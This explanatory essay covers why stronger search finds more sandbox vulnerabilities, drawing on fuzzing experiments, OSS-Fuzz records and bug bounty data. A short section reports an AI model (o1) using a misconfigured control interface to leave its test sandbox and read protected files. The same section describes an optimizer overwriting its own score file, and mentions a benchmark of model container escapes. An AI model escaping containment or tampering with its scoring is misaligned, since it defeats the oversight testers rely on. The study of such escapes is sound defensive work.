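# Why stronger search finds more sandbox vulnerabilities: evidence from fuzzing, bug bounties, emulators and AI systems

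## Sandboxes, holes and what it means to search harder

A sandbox is an environment that lets a program run while restricting what it can read, change or reach outside. The most general definition in NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes a controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources except those it is authorized to use. People use sandboxes when they have to run code they have no reason to trust, such as a stranger's web page or a customer's program on a rented server. Developers and testers of AI systems now use them too, because these systems write and run their own code. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that sandboxes let testers observe what a model does and can do without real-world harm.

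A sandbox is software, and software has flaws. A hole is any flaw in a sandbox, from a coding error to a wrong setting, that lets the contained system do something the sandbox should have prevented. The number of holes found depends partly on how many exist and partly on how hard people or programs search for them.

### Three sandboxes

Sandboxes differ mostly in how the programs inside them interact with the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls memory, files, devices and the network, which an ordinary program cannot access directly. Instead, the program makes a system call, a request such as "open this file", which the kernel carries out or refuses. Linux has over 300 kinds of system call, and a mistake in the code behind any of them may give a program more access than it should have.

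The lightest of the three examples is a process, a running program with its own memory, inside a web browser. Browsers split their work among several processes because one part, the renderer, has to handle whatever a website sends. The design rules in *Sandbox*, a document from Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, treat the renderer as malicious code from almost the moment it starts. On Windows it runs with so few rights that it can open almost nothing by itself. When it needs something, it sends a request to a more privileged process, the broker, which checks the request against a policy. But the renderer still runs on the computer's own kernel. *Sandbox* acknowledges that a bug in Windows could let malware bypass the sandbox, since there is no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling a system service.

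A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it what looks like its own machine, with private files, a private list of processes and usually a private network address. NIST (2017) describes containers as operating system virtualization combined with software packaging. A container shares one kernel with the host (the machine it runs on) and with every other container there. A program in a container is therefore "only one system call away from host compromise", according to the documentation for gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google. Containers are sandboxes by the definition above, but weak ones. Lacasse (2018), a Google engineer who announced gVisor, went further and wrote that "Traditional Linux containers are not sandboxes". Google was promoting an alternative, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities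 for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites the Centre's guidance that standard containers are generally not a strong boundary on their own, and that operators should treat a virtual machine as the bare minimum.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs a complete operating system, including its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor manages communication between this inner kernel and the host. The contained program makes its system calls to the inner kernel, so exploiting a bug there gives it control of only the simulated computer. To get further, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor, in the code that imitates disks and network cards, or in the hardware. gVisor calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation but notes the drawback that each one reserves resources in advance and boots a separate kernel. Even so, gVisor's *Security Model*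 cites a flaw that a program could exploit without making any particular system call, and the Xen hypervisor was as vulnerable to it as ordinary kernels were.

The virtual machine is clearly a stronger sandbox than the other two. The browser process and the container are harder to rank. A container isolates more of a program's environment, but a browser's renderer process has far fewer rights than a program in a container with default settings, and may well be harder to break out of.

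Isolating the host is only part of sandboxing an AI system. AISI sorts restrictions along three axes: which tools a model may use, whether it can access the host, and what it can reach over the network. Even if its virtual machine has no flaws, a model with an open internet connection can still reach systems that its testers wanted to keep it from.

### From flaw to escape

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break a security rule, and a hole is a vulnerability in a sandbox. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, from a US center that coordinates the reporting of such flaws, attributes them to configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment, as well as programming mistakes. For example, a container has a hole if an administrator gives it write access to the host's disk, even if all its code is correct.

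An exploit is a working input or sequence of actions that uses a vulnerability. IEEE's *Exploit* describes the vulnerability as a flaw that exists in theory and the exploit as the mechanism that turns it into an attack. In Dirty Cow, a Linux bug that gVisor uses as its example, the vulnerability was an error in how the kernel handled a fresh page of memory. The exploit was a program that gained control of system memory by timing its threads to act at the moment when the error mattered.

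A contained system escapes when it successfully uses a hole to gain access outside the sandbox. Marchand and colleagues built a test of whether language models can break out of containers. To keep the results unambiguous, they count a model as having escaped if it returns the text of a certain file on the host.

One usable hole is enough for that, while the defender has to close every hole that the contained system might find. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson quantified this imbalance in *Why Information Security is Hard*. Suppose a large program has 1,000,000 bugs, and a tester needs on average 1,000,000,000 hours to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10,000,000 hours a year has about a 1% chance of finding any particular bug, and so finds about 10,000. (Anderson printed 10% and 100,000,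 which do not follow from his inputs.) The defender has done ten thousand times as much testing, but there is still a 99% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. After ten years the defender's chance of having found any particular bug is just under 10%, but by then the attacker has about ten bugs. Anderson allows that perhaps only one bug in a hundred matters for security. The attacker then needs about a hundred helpers, which is still far less effort than the defender's.

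The model assumes that "different testers find different bugs". It treats every bug as equally hard to find, and both sides find bugs at random. If some bugs are much easier to find than others, attacker and defender will tend to find the same ones early, and the defender's extra hours will help more than Anderson's figures imply.

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor disputes the slogan that attackers need one vulnerability and defenders must be perfect. Sandboxing often forces an attacker to chain several vulnerabilities, and monitoring puts the demand for perfection on the attacker, since one careless move can reveal them. Gaynor considers defenders to be winning as long as finding and using vulnerabilities undetected costs more than the protected assets are worth. Attacks on browsers can require such chains. Firefox runs each website in its own sandboxed process, and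 according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, attackers try to combine a bug in the rendering code with another in the sandbox.

As Marchand and colleagues point out, an AI agent's operators deliberately let it run code inside the sandbox, so it starts further along the chain and does not have to break in first. It then needs only one hole to escape a sandbox with a single layer, but it usually needs one per layer to escape a container inside a virtual machine. Gaynor's criterion also depends on what it costs to find a vulnerability, and stronger search can lower that cost.

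### Finding a hole without wanting to escape

Unlike a human attacker, an optimizer can find a hole in a sandbox without knowing what a sandbox is or wanting to get past it. An optimizer is any process that tries many candidates and keeps those that score better. An evolutionary algorithm, for instance, makes random changes to a set of candidate programs, scores the results, drops the worst and repeats. Training an AI agent by trial and error works on the same principle, making actions that led to a high score more likely next time.

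Suppose engineers use an evolutionary algorithm to look for a faster program for sorting lists. Each candidate runs in a sandbox, a timer writes its running time to a file, and a shorter time gives a better score. Candidates should have no access to that file, but a mistake in the permissions leaves a hole. Eventually a random change produces a candidate that overwrites the file with a zero. This is the best score so far, so the algorithm keeps the candidate and builds the next round from it, as it would with a better way of sorting. The algorithm selects only by score, and nothing in the process represents a sandbox, a rule or a breach.

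The same mechanism also limits what such an optimizer will find. It selects for using a hole only when doing so raises the score, and it can reach the hole only through the changes it is able to make. A gap in the network filter wouldn't make a sorting program faster, so the algorithm might never find it.

Language models differ from this toy case because they have read about sandboxes and can reason about them, but an ordinary goal can still lead them to a hole. Marchand and colleagues recount an example from OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which had to recover a hidden text in a hacking exercise. The model came upon a misconfigured control interface on the machine hosting the exercise and, to finish the task, used it to leave the sandbox and read protected files.

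### More attempts and better attempts

Searching harder can mean increasing search volume, the number of attempts, or search quality, the chance that each attempt hits a given vulnerability. Search power combines the two. Someone who has lost a gold ring on a beach can walk the beach more often, which adds volume, or bring a metal detector, which adds quality. The detector makes each walk far more likely to turn up the ring, but it doesn't help find a lost wooden button. Similarly, a better method for finding vulnerabilities raises the odds of finding some and leaves the odds for others unchanged.

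If each attempt hits a certain vulnerability with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hit in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Greater search volume raises *n*, the number of attempts, while better search quality raises *p*, the chance that each attempt succeeds. If *p* is one in a thousand, 100 attempts give about a 10% chance of success, and 1,000 attempts give about 63%. If *p* is one in a trillion, even a million attempts give a chance of one in a million. If *p* is zero because the method cannot reach the faulty code, more attempts make no difference.

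Fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it very many generated inputs, works mostly through volume. Mozilla finds it fruitful but uneven, because some parts of a browser are harder to fuzz than others. Elite researchers find bugs that fuzzers miss, largely by reasoning through the source code, which is slow work that few people can do. With language models, the distinction between more attempts and better ones blurs somewhat, because an operator can use the same amount of computation for many short attempts or a few long ones, and the longer ones may also be better.

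### Three claims

The idea that stronger search finds more holes contains three separate claims:

1. More attempts find more holes.
2. A more capable searcher finds holes that a weaker one would practically never find.
3. Therefore no defender can list all the holes in advance.

Taken literally, the claim about attempts is close to arithmetic. By the formula above, as long as a hole remains that the searcher can hit, every further attempt raises the chance of finding it. But it takes evidence to determine whether doubling the attempts doubles the finds or adds only a handful, and whether the finds ever stop.

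The claim about capability is harder to test. A searcher that finds more in the same week may only be faster, in which case a weaker one could catch up with more time or more computers. The claim holds only if the weaker searcher's *p* for some holes is so small that no practical number of attempts makes up for it. Mozilla's evidence is mixed. Its work with one AI model led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox, and its work with a stronger model led to fixes for 271, yet the team saw none that an elite human researcher could not have found. But that is easier to judge afterwards, because an expert who understands a bug when shown it would not necessarily have found it.

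The claim about defenders does not follow from the other two, despite its "therefore". If ten coins are hidden in a dark room, more searching finds more coins, and a person with a flashlight finds coins that a person without one would miss. But someone with a flashlight and enough time will still find all ten. Anderson's model also has a finite number of bugs. On his figures, the expected number of unfound bugs falls below one after about 14 billion hours of testing, which would take his defender nearly 1,400 years. The defender fails in that model because the testing budget is too small.

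The conclusion needs further premises, each open to dispute. One is that there are too many holes for the effort available. *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (Schneier, 2015) directed readers to a column by the security analyst Dan Geer on whether vulnerabilities are dense or sparse. Each repair meaningfully reduces the number left if they are sparse, but hardly matters if they are dense. A second premise is that defenders must find and fix holes one at a time. Anderson himself names two ways around that. A single change, such as a new compiler, may remove a whole class of bugs, and designers may make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. The argument also assumes either that new holes appear as fast as old ones are removed, or that the defender cannot search as well as the system the sandbox has to contain.

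Mozilla rejects the conclusion for software like Firefox. It writes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders with strong AI models can now find them all. Its one reservation is that code written with AI could become too complex for people to understand, with bugs growing more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Defenders whose search has stopped finding holes also can't be sure that none remain, because a stronger search might find more. Marchand and colleagues give a similar warning about models that fail to escape within a given token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. Such a failure does not rule out a vulnerability.

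## Fuzzing experiments: each new bug costs more than the last

The effect of extra searching is easier to measure for fuzzers than for people, because a fuzzer's attempts can be counted. Each attempt is a single run of a program on one input and often takes less than a thousandth of a second. Researchers have plotted bugs found against attempts for hundreds of programs. Most of these bugs are not vulnerabilities, and the programs are mainly ordinary software such as image libraries and databases, but the relationship between attempts and bugs found is the same for a sandbox.

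### How a fuzzer works

In the early 1990s Miller and colleagues ran 88 programs on random strings, and over 24% of the programs crashed, as Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Raise or Check?*. The simplest fuzzers still work this way. Most current ones also use feedback about coverage, the part of a program's code that an input causes to run. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the procedure of a coverage-guided fuzzer, which goes roughly as follows:

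1. The user supplies some starting inputs, or seeds, such as a few valid image files for a program that displays images. The fuzzer runs the program on them and notes which code they reach.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection and makes a random change to it, such as flipping a bit.
3. It runs the program on the changed input and watches for errors, such as a crash, a hang or an attempt to read memory that the program should not touch.
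4. If an error occurs, the fuzzer reports it along with the input.
5. If no error occurs but the input reached new code, the fuzzer adds the input to its collection.
6. It then picks another input and carries on until its time runs out.

A coverage-guided fuzzer is thus an optimizer that keeps the inputs that reach new code. Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist who studies fuzzing, showed how much this helps in a talk at It Will Never Work in Theory, an event on software research. His example program reads four characters, compares them one at a time with "bad!", and crashes only if all four match. Each character can take 256 values, so a fuzzer that picks all four at random needs about 4 billion attempts on average (256 to the fourth power).

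Now suppose a coverage-guided fuzzer starts from a random input and changes one character at a time. It has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the first position and a 1 in 256 chance of putting a "b" there, so this step takes about 1,024 attempts. The new input passes the first check and reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it. The fuzzer now splits its attempts between two inputs, only one of which is useful, so the next correct character takes about 2,048 attempts. The last two take about 3,072 and 4,096, for a total of roughly 10,000. A fuzzer that favors inputs reaching rarely visited code wastes fewer attempts on the older inputs and needs only about 4,000.

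Even the plain version cuts the number of attempts by a factor of about 400,000. This gain in search quality depends on how the program is written. If the program compared all four characters at once, a half-correct input would reach no new code, so the fuzzer would have nothing to build on.

White-box fuzzing analyzes the program's code to work out an input for every path through it. Böhme's example has five paths, so a white-box fuzzer that tries them in random order needs about three attempts on average. Böhme's computer generates 4 billion random inputs in 6.3 seconds, so the white-box fuzzer would be slower than random guessing if its analysis took more than about two seconds per input. Choosing better inputs therefore helps only if it doesn't slow the fuzzer too much. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) likewise attributes much of a fuzzer's success to throughput, the number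 of inputs it tries in a given time.

### Böhme and Falk's experiments

Given the value of throughput, the obvious way to find more bugs is to add computers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, investigated how much this helps, using almost 300 open-source programs and over four years of processor time. They worked with LibFuzzer and AFL, two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, and three sets of programs:

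- 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, on which they ran LibFuzzer for six hours, four times each.
- 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with at least one known vulnerability, on which they ran LibFuzzer for six hours, twenty times each.
- Six other programs, such as the network analyzer Wireshark, on which they ran AFL for four days, ten times each. For one of them, libxml2, they extended the runs to 90 days.

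Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by rescaling time instead of running more computers. They treated a "machine" as a unit of speed, so two machines try twice as many inputs per minute as one. If a single machine found a bug after 60 minutes, they counted the bug as found after 30 minutes on two machines, or 15 minutes on four. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead.

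Böhme and Falk found that each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of new finds. If going from one machine to two turns up one more bug, it takes four machines to find another, eight to find the next, and about a thousand to find ten more in all. They call this an exponential cost. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, they counted how many runs had crashed within 45 minutes, since LibFuzzer stops at the first crash. A straight line fitted against the number of doublings explained 98.8% of the variation in that count. For the known vulnerabilities in the test suite, a straight line explained between 97% and 99%.

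For some programs the returns were even worse. With AFL, the number of useful inputs grew linearly for three of the six programs and more slowly for the other three. On Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, by contrast, coverage suddenly began to grow faster. Böhme and Falk ran it for three months, the equivalent of 2,880 machines for 45 minutes, and found two straight stretches with different slopes. They therefore word their law cautiously, as linear growth "or less", though even that doesn't quite describe the bend in libxml2.

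Finding the same bugs again takes much less computing than finding new ones. Doubling the number of machines halves the time, however many there already are. On the OSS-Fuzz programs, one machine needed 5 hours and 55 minutes to crash 166 runs, while 512 machines needed less than a minute. For the known vulnerabilities in the test suite, 512 machines cut the time from 5 hours and 40 minutes to less than a minute.

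The result for known bugs follows from the method, since dividing six hours by 512 gives 42 seconds. It would hold for any fuzzer whose machines cooperated perfectly. The result for new bugs is more informative about real fuzzing, because the rescaling doesn't force discoveries to slow at that rate. But the measured range is short. A six-hour run contains only eight 45-minute periods, so the OSS-Fuzz data cover the step from one machine to eight. The vulnerability data go up to 256 machines, for campaigns of one minute. Böhme and Falk extrapolate far beyond these ranges when they imagine an attacker and a defender with millions of machines.

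Böhme and Falk also made the OSS-Fuzz programs easier to search than they are in practice. Many projects supply seeds so good that LibFuzzer stopped discovering anything new soon after it started, so they removed the seeds. They also excluded programs that crashed or stopped yielding new coverage within the first few minutes. In this respect, the experiment represents early fuzzing of a new program better than continued fuzzing of a well-tested one.

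The simulated gains also depend on the assumption that machines share useful inputs perfectly. In a preliminary test, Böhme and Falk ran up to 32 real fuzzers side by side. Coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share useful inputs did not scale much better than fuzzers with no coverage feedback, but they did far better when they drew on a common collection. A group of computers that shares inputs poorly will therefore gain less from each doubling than the simulated machines did.

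### The discovery curve

A simple formula can reproduce this pattern. It extends the earlier formula for a single vulnerability to a program with many bugs, some much easier to hit than others. Call the chance of hitting bug number *i* in one attempt *p*ᵢ. The expected number of bugs found in *n* attempts is the sum of the chances of finding each one:

S(*n*) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*].

This is the discovery curve, the expected number of distinct bugs found as a function of the number of attempts. Expected values always add up, so the sum is right even if the bugs aren't independent. The formula assumes that each *p*ᵢ stays the same throughout the search, which is true of a fuzzer that guesses at random. A coverage-guided fuzzer raises some of the probabilities as it collects better inputs, so Böhme and Falk use the formula to explain random fuzzing and rely on their experiments for the coverage-guided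 kind.

Suppose a program has eight bugs, and the chances of hitting them in one attempt are 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and so on down to 10⁻⁹. After 10,000 attempts, a fuzzer has almost certainly found the two easiest. It has a 63% chance of having found the 10⁻⁴ bug, a 10% chance of having found the 10⁻⁵ bug, and about a 1% chance of having found any of the other four. On average, it finds about 2.7 bugs.

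With 100,000 attempts, each bug is as likely to be found as the next easier one was before. The 10⁻⁴ bug is almost certain to be found, the 10⁻⁵ bug has a 63% chance, and the expected total is about 3.7. Each further tenfold increase in attempts adds one bug to the expected total, until few bugs are left. The last column of the table shows the results for a better method, explained below.

| Attempts | Bugs expected | Bugs expected with the better method |
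|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 1 million | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 million | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 100 million | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 1 billion | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 10 billion | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The pace is steady because a fuzzer typically needs about 1/*p* attempts to find a bug that each attempt has probability *p* of triggering. It will almost certainly miss the bug with far fewer attempts and find it with far more. If the bugs' probabilities are spread evenly across powers of ten, the fuzzer finds about the same number of new bugs with each tenfold increase in attempts.

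Suppose someone programs a file format into the fuzzer, and this raises the chance of hitting just one bug from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ per attempt. The fuzzer now has a 63% chance of finding that bug within 10,000 attempts, where the old method would have needed 100 million. For this bug, the better method has the same effect as making 10,000 times as many attempts, without any extra computers.

The better method does not help find the other seven bugs. At 10,000 attempts, it raises the expected total from 2.7 to 3.4, while making ten thousand times as many attempts with the old method would have raised it to 6.7. The better method's advantage also fades at the bottom of the table, where the old method makes enough attempts to find the one bug it helps with anyway. The total number of bugs a method finds may therefore be a poor warning that it can easily reach a particular vulnerability.

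The law allows each doubling of the machines to find many bugs. In one of their simulations, Böhme and Falk gave a program 1,000 bugs and spread their probabilities evenly over 32 doublings. Each doubling then finds about 31 more bugs, at least in the middle of the range. The number of machines needed still grows exponentially, since finding the next 31 bugs requires doubling the machines again.

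The law depends on the bugs differing widely in difficulty. If all eight bugs had the same 10⁻⁵ chance of being found on each attempt, a fuzzer would find on average 0.8 of them in 10,000 attempts, 5.1 in 100,000 and practically all eight in a million. Early in such a search, doubling the attempts roughly doubles the number of bugs found. Anderson's model of attackers and defenders assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, but Böhme and Falk's data are evidence against that assumption, at least for fuzzing.

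This pattern also fails if only one bug is left. Doubling the attempts then nearly doubles the chance of finding that bug, until that chance gets close to certainty. Böhme and Falk compare this to buying more lottery tickets. A searcher who has found nothing for a month doesn't know whether one bug remains or a thousand.

In their data, individual vulnerabilities vary widely in how hard they are to find. LibFuzzer found the one in c-ares, a networking library, within 20 seconds in all twenty runs on a single machine. It never found the ones in HarfBuzz and Little CMS, two other libraries in the suite. As the number of simulated machines grew, many of the remaining vulnerabilities went from almost never found to almost always found in the way the formula predicts, though at different numbers of machines.

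Other studies also find diminishing returns, but they differ on how fast the returns diminish. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which coverage grew with the logarithm of time, the same pattern as Böhme and Falk's. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses a formula in which the rate of discovery falls as *n*^(−α), so a larger α means a faster decline. When α = 1, each doubling of *n* yields the same number of finds. If α is larger, the total levels off, and if it is smaller, the total keeps growing, at least in theory. Lohn and Jackson give values between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzing without coverage feedback, so the discovery rate of those fuzzers fell much faster than Böhme and Falk's law implies.

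### Better fuzzers against more machines

When Böhme and Falk presented their findings on Twitter, several practitioners replied that the field should build better fuzzers. Andrey Konovalov said this was the way to find new bugs faster. Cornelius Aschermann added that how hard a bug is to find is not fixed, and that better ways of changing inputs and better feedback can reduce the effort "by orders of magnitude". His example was a fuzzer that uses the grammar of its input format to reach more code with a fraction of the computing power. Böhme and Falk agree that the field needs smarter fuzzers.

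These replies amount to raising some of the *p*ᵢ in the discovery curve. If a program reads source code, for example, almost every random string fails at the first syntax check, so the bugs behind that check have a tiny *p*. A fuzzer that uses a grammar to write valid source code gets past the check every time. But somebody has to build the generator, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* counts this among fuzzing's few problems of scale.

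*DynamiQ* (2025) describes a system that divides fuzzing among several processor cores according to the program's structure, so that the cores repeat less of one another's work. Going from five cores to fifteen increased the number of code branches it reached by only 6.65%. In a separate test, DynamiQ and several existing fuzzers each ran on five cores for 24 hours, and DynamiQ found the most distinct bugs. This fits the practitioners' view, although DynamiQ's developers ran the comparison themselves. The two tests also don't show how many extra cores would match a better method, because the first counted branches and the second counted bugs.

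Kato and colleagues' system predicts on which days developers are likely to have added a vulnerability to a project and schedules extra fuzzing for those days. It was tested only in simulation, with 968 vulnerabilities. The best way of using the predictions took about 92 extra fuzzing sessions per vulnerability found, compared with about 172 for a rule that didn't use them. This gain came from better scheduling, without any improvement to the fuzzer itself.

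Some reported gains are larger. FuzzGuard, which discards inputs that it predicts will not reach the target code, was up to 17 times as fast as AFLGo in a test on 45 real vulnerabilities. AFLGo is a fuzzer that steers toward code chosen in advance, so the location to search was already known. SyzRisk, a Linux kernel fuzzer that concentrates on risky code changes, improved the time to expose bugs by 61% over an established kernel fuzzer.

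These gains are useful but far smaller than the factor of 400,000 in Böhme's four-character example. A fuzzer that finds every bug 17 times as fast has gained about four doublings in speed. If each doubling yields one more bug, it finds four more bugs, and then each new bug again takes more work than the last. A general speedup has the same effect as running more tests. A new method escapes the law only if it makes bugs that were practically out of reach easy to find, as the grammar does, and even then it soon runs out of them.

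Lohn and Jackson explored the same choice with a model. Using the discovery rate of human bug hunters as a baseline, they compared a searcher that works ten times as fast with a more creative one, whose discovery rate falls more slowly because its α is ten times smaller. The faster searcher may find more at first, but the more creative one eventually overtakes it and stays ahead. Lohn and Jackson chose these improvements as illustrations, so the model does not predict which kind of progress will occur.

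### Years of fuzzing at OSS-Fuzz

Experiments like Böhme and Falk's test a fixed version of a program, but real software keeps changing. OSS-Fuzz has been fuzzing real projects since 2016, usually in short sessions at least once a day, and reports the bugs it finds. By 2023 it had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 other bugs. According to Kato and colleagues, it covered 1,320 projects by August 2025.

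Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bug reports from 316 projects, covering May 2016 to October 2020. In many projects, long quiet periods alternated with bursts in which the fuzzers found many bugs in quick succession. This pattern is common in evolutionary algorithms, where one lucky change can make many others possible. For example, an input that gets past a difficult check gives the fuzzer access to all the code behind it. Google's scheduling may also contribute to the bursts, because it gives more computing power to the parts of a project where fuzzers are currently making progress.

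A period with no new bugs is therefore poor evidence that a program has none left. The eight-bug example makes the search look smoother than it is, because it shows an average and keeps every *p*ᵢ constant. A coverage-guided fuzzer can be stuck for months and then find several bugs in a day on the same number of machines.

The pattern is more regular when averaged over many projects. Zhu and Böhme (2021), in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, found that a project new to OSS-Fuzz usually generates two or three bug reports a day at first. Once fuzzing has found most of the old bugs, the rate falls to three or four a week and stays there, whereas the discovery curve for an unchanging program implies that it should keep falling.

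This happens because developers keep adding bugs. In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, Zhu and Böhme traced 77% of about 23,000 bugs to recent code changes. The chance that a reported bug comes from an identifiable change rises from 20% for a project's first bug to 92% after a few hundred reports. Fuzzers mostly find old bugs at first, then mostly new ones, many of which are easy to find because nobody has searched the new code before.

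The largest study of OSS-Fuzz shows the same two phases. Shirai and colleagues analyzed about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions, typically about ten minutes long, from 878 projects that OSS-Fuzz had each covered for at least a year. Fuzzers found bugs in 36% of projects in their first session and 20% in their second. By the 26th session the share had dropped to 4.9%. It then declined only slightly, staying around a median of 2.19% over more than two thousand further sessions.

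For a fixed program, the law predicts that every doubling of the number of sessions adds the same number of bugs, so finds per session should be inversely proportional to the number of sessions so far. Between session 26 and session 2,263, the last in the analysis, they should have dropped by a factor of about 87, from 4.9% of projects to less than 0.1%. The actual rate stayed many times higher. The comparison is rough, since Shirai and colleagues counted projects with a finding and not individual bugs, and far fewer projects had reached the later sessions. Developers may also have improved their fuzzing setups. But new code is the most likely main reason the rate stayed high, given what Zhu and Böhme found.

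The coverage records support this. Coverage had risen in 52% of the sessions that found a bug and fallen in 28%. In sessions that found none, it had stayed exactly the same 61% of the time. Shirai and colleagues suggest that falls in coverage probably reflect large code changes, which add parts the fuzzer has not yet reached. They recommend fuzzing more after such changes and less when code has stayed the same for a long time.

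How long a bug survives under this continuous search depends on when the count starts. Ding and Le Goues count from the point where OSS-Fuzz's records show the crash first appeared, and report a median of 5 days to detection. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, count from the code change that most likely created the faulty lines. They found a median life of 324 days, although developers usually fixed a bug within 2 days of its detection. Both results can be right, because a faulty line may sit in a program for most of a year before another change, or a new fuzzing setup, makes it possible to trigger.

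For sandboxes, the age of the code therefore matters as well as the amount of searching. If a sandbox doesn't change, continuing to search it should turn up fewer and fewer new bugs for the same effort. If its developers keep adding features, they also keep adding bugs with a high *p*, which a searcher of modest power may find.

### Bugs that a fuzzer does not notice

Because a fuzzer has no description of what a program is supposed to do, it can report only bugs that produce a signal it can detect automatically, usually a crash or a hang. Developers can also build the program with sanitizers, tools that raise an error when the program misuses memory or performs certain other forbidden operations. Some serious bugs can be detected only with sanitizers, because a program that reads a few bytes too many often keeps running normally.

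Ding and Le Goues found that 52% of the bugs in OSS-Fuzz's records mainly stop a program from working. Timeouts, in which the program takes too long, were the most common type. Another 23% were signs of faulty logic, such as a division by zero. About 14% could let an attacker read private memory, and 2% could let them write beyond the memory set aside for a piece of data, which is one way to take control of a program. Keller and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz classed 21% of the bugs it found as security-related.

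The memory errors matter for sandboxes because one in a kernel or hypervisor can be a hole in the sandbox. But many holes never cause an error. If a container has write access to the host's disk by mistake, a program inside it can write there successfully. A browser's broker process may approve a request that its policy should have refused, and both the broker and the process that made the request will keep running normally. A fuzzer could trigger either hole thousands of times and record every attempt as an ordinary run.

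Developers can help a fuzzer detect more kinds of bugs by writing assertions, which are checks that stop the program when it breaks a stated rule. For example, an assertion could stop the broker before it opens a file outside a permitted folder. Ding and Le Goues counted 1,693 assertion violations among the OSS-Fuzz bugs, so the technique works. But somebody has to think of each rule and express it exactly, and no assertion exists for the holes that nobody thought of.

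A fuzzer also misses bugs in code that it never runs. To fuzz a program, developers write a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the program. This connecting code determines which parts of the program the inputs can reach, and *p* is zero for a bug in any other part. Gao and colleagues, cited by Shirai and colleagues, attributed 61.7% of the obstacles that stop coverage from growing to the design of this code. In Mbed TLS, an encryption library, the code base grew steadily over 2,247 coverage reports while the number of lines that the fuzzers ran hardly changed.

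## Bug bounties and vulnerability records: what more and different searchers find

A person can recognize flaws that don't cause a crash, which a fuzzer would miss. Many companies pay outsiders to look for such flaws, and the records of their findings are the best evidence on how discoveries increase as more and different people join a search.

### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty is an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its software. The organization announces which products people may attack and what it will pay. It checks each report and, if the report is valid, pays the researcher and fixes the flaw. Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, pioneered the idea in 1995, and by 2016 the Pentagon had announced a program.

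Bug bounty programs typically pay only the first person to report a vulnerability, and Chromium and Firefox set their rewards mostly by severity, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023).

Bounty data is harder to interpret than fuzzing data. A bounty program records reports, but not the hours researchers spend searching without finding anything. Researchers also choose to look where they expect to be first or to earn the most. They differ from one another too, so each has a different set of *p*ᵢ in the discovery curve. An extra machine in a fuzzing campaign makes more attempts of the same kind, but an extra researcher may know about something that nobody else on the program has studied.

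### One researcher and a crowd

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examines 35 public programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organizations. It looks at how quickly one researcher runs out of bugs to find, and whether new researchers make up for it.

Their model starts with a researcher who is certain to find one bug in a program. After each find, the researcher finds another with probability β, which is less than 1, and otherwise finds no more. The chance of making at least *k* further finds is therefore β^*k*. If β is one half, the average researcher finds two bugs, and only about one in 500 finds at least ten. A hundred such researchers would find about 200 bugs if no two found the same one.

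In the HackerOne data, the frequency of a researcher's *k*th find in a single program fell roughly as *k*^(−1.85), which makes tenth finds about 70 times rarer than first ones. A researcher's total earnings from the program grew about 25-fold by the tenth find, which was not enough to offset that rarity. For researchers who spread their work over many programs, tenth finds were only about 11 times rarer than first ones, and the growth in earnings slightly more than offset this. Researchers therefore earn more by moving to other programs than by continuing to search the same one, and they behave accordingly. In the simplest of Maillart and colleagues' regressions, each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program.

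Across the 35 bounty programs, the number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs found. In Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments, each doubling of the machines added only a fixed number of bugs. Maillart and colleagues explain the bounty result with a theory by Brady and colleagues, in which each tester runs the software in a slightly different environment and so exposes bugs that others would not. They advise programs to recruit new people rather than work harder to keep those who have already done well.

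The exponent probably overstates what newcomers add. It comes from comparing different programs, and a large product with many bugs will attract many researchers and receive many reports even if each newcomer adds little. The data also include only paid rewards, so a researcher who found nothing, or only duplicates, would presumably not appear. Everyone counted would then have at least one find, so the number of finds is unlikely to be much smaller than the number of researchers.

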